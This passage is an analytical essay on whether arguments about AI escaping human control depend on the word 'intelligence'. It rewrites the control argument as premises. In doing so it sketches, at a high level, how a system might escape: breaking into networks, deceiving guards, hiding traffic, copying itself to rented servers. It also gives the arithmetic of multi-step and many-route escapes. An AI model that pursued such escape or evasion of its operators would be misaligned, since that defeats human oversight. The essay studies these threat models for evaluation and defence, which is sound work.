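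In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that skill at achieving goals is enough for both premises. He imagines an AI whose goal is to produce as many paperclips as possible. It could consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, but it would need a standard for "better", and its only standard is the number of paperclips. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it would keep its original goal. Häggström leaves some questions open because objective moral truths, if they exist, could change the outcome.

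If we apply Chalmers's test and drop the word "intelligence", the two sides still disagree about whether a system that reasons well about everything, including ethics, would let its conclusions change what it does. Häggström partly protects his answer from evidence. When a biologist asked him why a paperclip-making AI could not come to see that ecosystems matter more, he said that if it switched for that reason, its goal had never been simply to make paperclips. Researchers could avoid this problem by studying behavior. They could train a system to pursue some result, give it good reasons to stop, and see whether it stops.

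### The control argument rewritten

In many popular discussions, people argue that AI will escape human control because it will become more intelligent than humans, and more intelligent creatures control less intelligent ones, as humans control the fate of chimpanzees.

Carlsmith calls the comparison between humans facing advanced AI and chimpanzees facing humans suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also had no influence over how humans evolved, while people can shape many features of the AI they build. The word "intelligent" hides a gap in the argument, because calling one party more intelligent doesn't explain how it gains control of the other.

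Here is a version without the word, for a system that a company runs on its own computers.

1. The system is better than the best human specialists at breaking into computer networks and at deceiving the people who guard them.
2. It can carry out plans that take weeks, and revise them when something goes wrong.
3. It knows how its operators would respond to an escape, and uses that knowledge when it plans.
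4. In some situation that it meets in ordinary use, escaping would help it achieve an objective, and it tries to escape.
5. It has what it needs to begin, such as a network connection and outside computers that could run it.
6. The people and software responsible for stopping it fail.

Therefore the system escapes its operators' control.

The conclusion strictly needs only the last three premises: the system tries, it has the means to begin, and nobody stops it. The premises about skill, planning and knowledge are reasons to expect the defenders to fail. The shorter argument made greater intelligence seem enough by itself.

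People can test each premise separately. To test the skills, a company can have the system and a team of specialists attack the same protected network, much as it would when checking whether a model had reached a capability threshold for cyberattacks. To test planning, it can assign work that lasts for weeks and change the conditions halfway through. To test knowledge, Carlsmith suggests questions such as "what would happen if I had access to more computing power". The system must also use what it knows, so testers would have to check whether its plans change when it learns that someone intends to switch it off.

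The premise that a system would try to escape is the hardest to test. Researchers can build a simulated office in which escaping would help a system finish its work, but the result depends heavily on the setting. In Hoscilowicz's written scenarios, adding a short instruction made a large difference. A system that can tell a test from real use might also behave well only in the test. The systems that do best on the premise about knowledge are the most likely to be able to tell, so their good behavior in a test is the weakest evidence.

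Operators have the most control over a system's access. They can list what the system is connected to and remove some of those connections, whatever they believe about its abilities.

Rewriting the argument also makes it easier to see where it moves from what a system can do to what it wants. A locksmith has the skill to open the neighbors' doors but no wish to. Some writers connect the two by assuming that a capable system will maximize something. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* explains why that assumption matters. A person who wants everything to be red and a person who wants everything to be a cube could agree on red cubes, but if each wants as much as possible of what they like, they will fight over energy. A system can tend to bring about an outcome in many situations without taking every opportunity to promote it, and getting better at a skill such as hacking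 does not make it more of a maximizer.

A program that copies itself to a rented server has left its operators' control, but it is still a long way from controlling anybody else. Carlsmith gives this further step its own premises, which are that AI systems seeking power do more than a trillion dollars' worth of damage, and that the problem then grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky argues that superintelligence isn't necessary for this step. He thinks human-like skills would be enough for a "civilization-level problem" if AI systems sought to disempower humanity and were about as numerous as people. Analysts can at least estimate the number of copies from the supply of computers.

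People can also assign a probability to each premise, which helps a skeptic and a pessimist find where they disagree. In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance that systems with his three properties would become possible and affordable by 2070 at about 65 percent, and the chance of the whole catastrophe at about 5 percent. These figures imply that his five remaining premises had a combined chance of about 8 percent if the first one held. By May 2022 he had raised the overall figure to more than 10 percent. Splitting an argument into many steps can make the result too low if the steps tend to be true together and the later probabilities don't allow for it. Ten steps at 80 percent each, for example, multiply to 11 percent.

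### Tasks nobody has listed

If engineers made computer networks impossible to break into, the rewritten argument would fail at its first premise, but few people who believed the original would be reassured. They expect a sufficiently capable system to find a way out that nobody had listed. Similarly, a beginner playing a chess champion can be sure of losing without knowing which move will lose the game.

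A longer list wouldn't fully make up for this loss. But the beginner is confident because of the champion's record at chess. No system has a record of escaping from determined people by methods nobody foresaw, so the general claim is harder to support as well as harder to state. Carlsmith keeps part of the general claim by writing "some set of tasks" that bring power and giving only examples. He adds that these tasks can change a great deal as technology and society do, which is a good reason not to fix the list in advance.

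Dropping the word would also deprive the argument of a short way to describe transfer from one field to another. *The Problem*, a recent statement of the case for extreme danger, predicts that systems with "human-level generality" will lead quickly to AI that substantially surpasses people in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that automating research and development would not be sufficient for superintelligence. Without general terms, both sides would have to ask about each pair of fields separately, for example whether AI that is better at AI research produces successors that are better at negotiating or at running an army. Ten fields would give ninety such questions, because skill might transfer in only one direction between two fields. Correlations between benchmarks give some support for expecting transfer,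 but they come mostly from tasks that developers had reason to work on.

Abilities also combine. To escape, a system might have to break into a server, pay for computing time, hide the traffic and persuade an employee not to report it. If it succeeds at each step half the time, and the steps are independent, it completes all four about 6 percent of the time. If it succeeds at each step 90 percent of the time, it completes all four about 66 percent of the time. Four separate scores that rose from 50 to 90 would look like ordinary progress, but the chance of completing the whole escape would rise about tenfold. Evaluators can test the whole sequence as a capability in its own right, but only if somebody has thought of that sequence.

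### Defining "general" without "intelligence"

An eliminativist can reply that we can discuss unlisted tasks without the word "intelligence". Evaluators could collect a large pool of tasks from many fields, written by people who had never seen the system, and draw some at random after its developers had finished. The more of these tasks the system passed, the more general it would be. Karnofsky's wage-based test similarly uses the 2016 economy as its pool, covering millions of jobs without naming any. Drexler's version is an "open-ended ability to develop novel capabilities".

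Using "generality" in place of "intelligence" arguably restores the old concept under another name. Müller and Cannon quote a definition that two AI researchers, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, distilled from more than seventy others: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Replacing the first word with "generality" gives roughly the eliminativist's proposal. Drexler does not dispute this. His 2019 subtitle calls comprehensive services a form of "General Intelligence", and his later review says that the ability to develop and coordinate general services "amounts to general intelligence".

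I think the answer is right about the concept, but the new wording still has advantages. It includes a pool of tasks and a success rate, which people can dispute, and it implies nothing about consciousness or motives. That should satisfy a critic who objects to the associations of "intelligence". But adopting the wording means accepting a general concept, as those who wanted to keep one had argued, so it won't satisfy a critic who believes there is nothing general to measure.

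Random sampling has limits too. A system that failed 6 percent of the pool would still pass all fifty sampled tasks about one time in twenty. The result also doesn't show how a system would do on tasks unlike those in the pool, and the original argument relied on those tasks.

An average success rate is the wrong figure for the control argument. It understates the risk, because a system needs only one way to escape. If a system had a hundred independent ways to escape and a 1 percent chance with each, its average success rate would be 1 percent. But if it tried them all, it would have a 63 percent chance of escaping at least once, provided that nobody stopped it after the early failures.

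### From a high score to unlimited power

The opposite worry is that a general word makes it too easy to credit AI with powers that nobody has shown it could have. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in nearly every field people care about. By that definition, a superintelligence would be far better than people at persuasion, but not necessarily able to persuade anyone of anything, because people may be hard to persuade however good the arguments are. Similarly, a careful child can draw at tic-tac-toe against any opponent, however intelligent the opponent is.

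The inference is even weaker when it starts from a test score. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) criticize linear models of intelligence, on which AI moves up a single scale from subhuman to superhuman. They expect AI to combine superhuman abilities in some fields with subhuman ones in others, in patterns unlike human ones. A person who proves hard theorems can almost certainly also plan a dinner party, but an AI has to be tested on each separately.

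Some critics conclude that the idea of superintelligence is useless. AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues against one group that it says considers superintelligence "somewhere between meaningless and impossible". Bostrom's definition is vague in borderline cases but not meaningless, since a system that performed worse than human experts in most fields would clearly fail to meet it. The definition does not explain how better performance leads to power, so a writer has to explain that separately for each field.

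AI may be dangerous even without extraordinary powers. *What if superintelligence is just weak?* responds to a skeptic who doubts that superintelligence would bring such powers. It describes a hypothetical future with a billion robots, in which AI does nearly all jobs and runs the armed forces, the media and critical infrastructure. These systems could do enormous harm without inventing a new weapon or outwitting anyone. This version of the argument depends much more on what AI has access to than on how skilled it is. A regulator can find out which programs are able to shut down a power grid by reading contracts and inspecting control rooms, without having to determine how capable the programs are.
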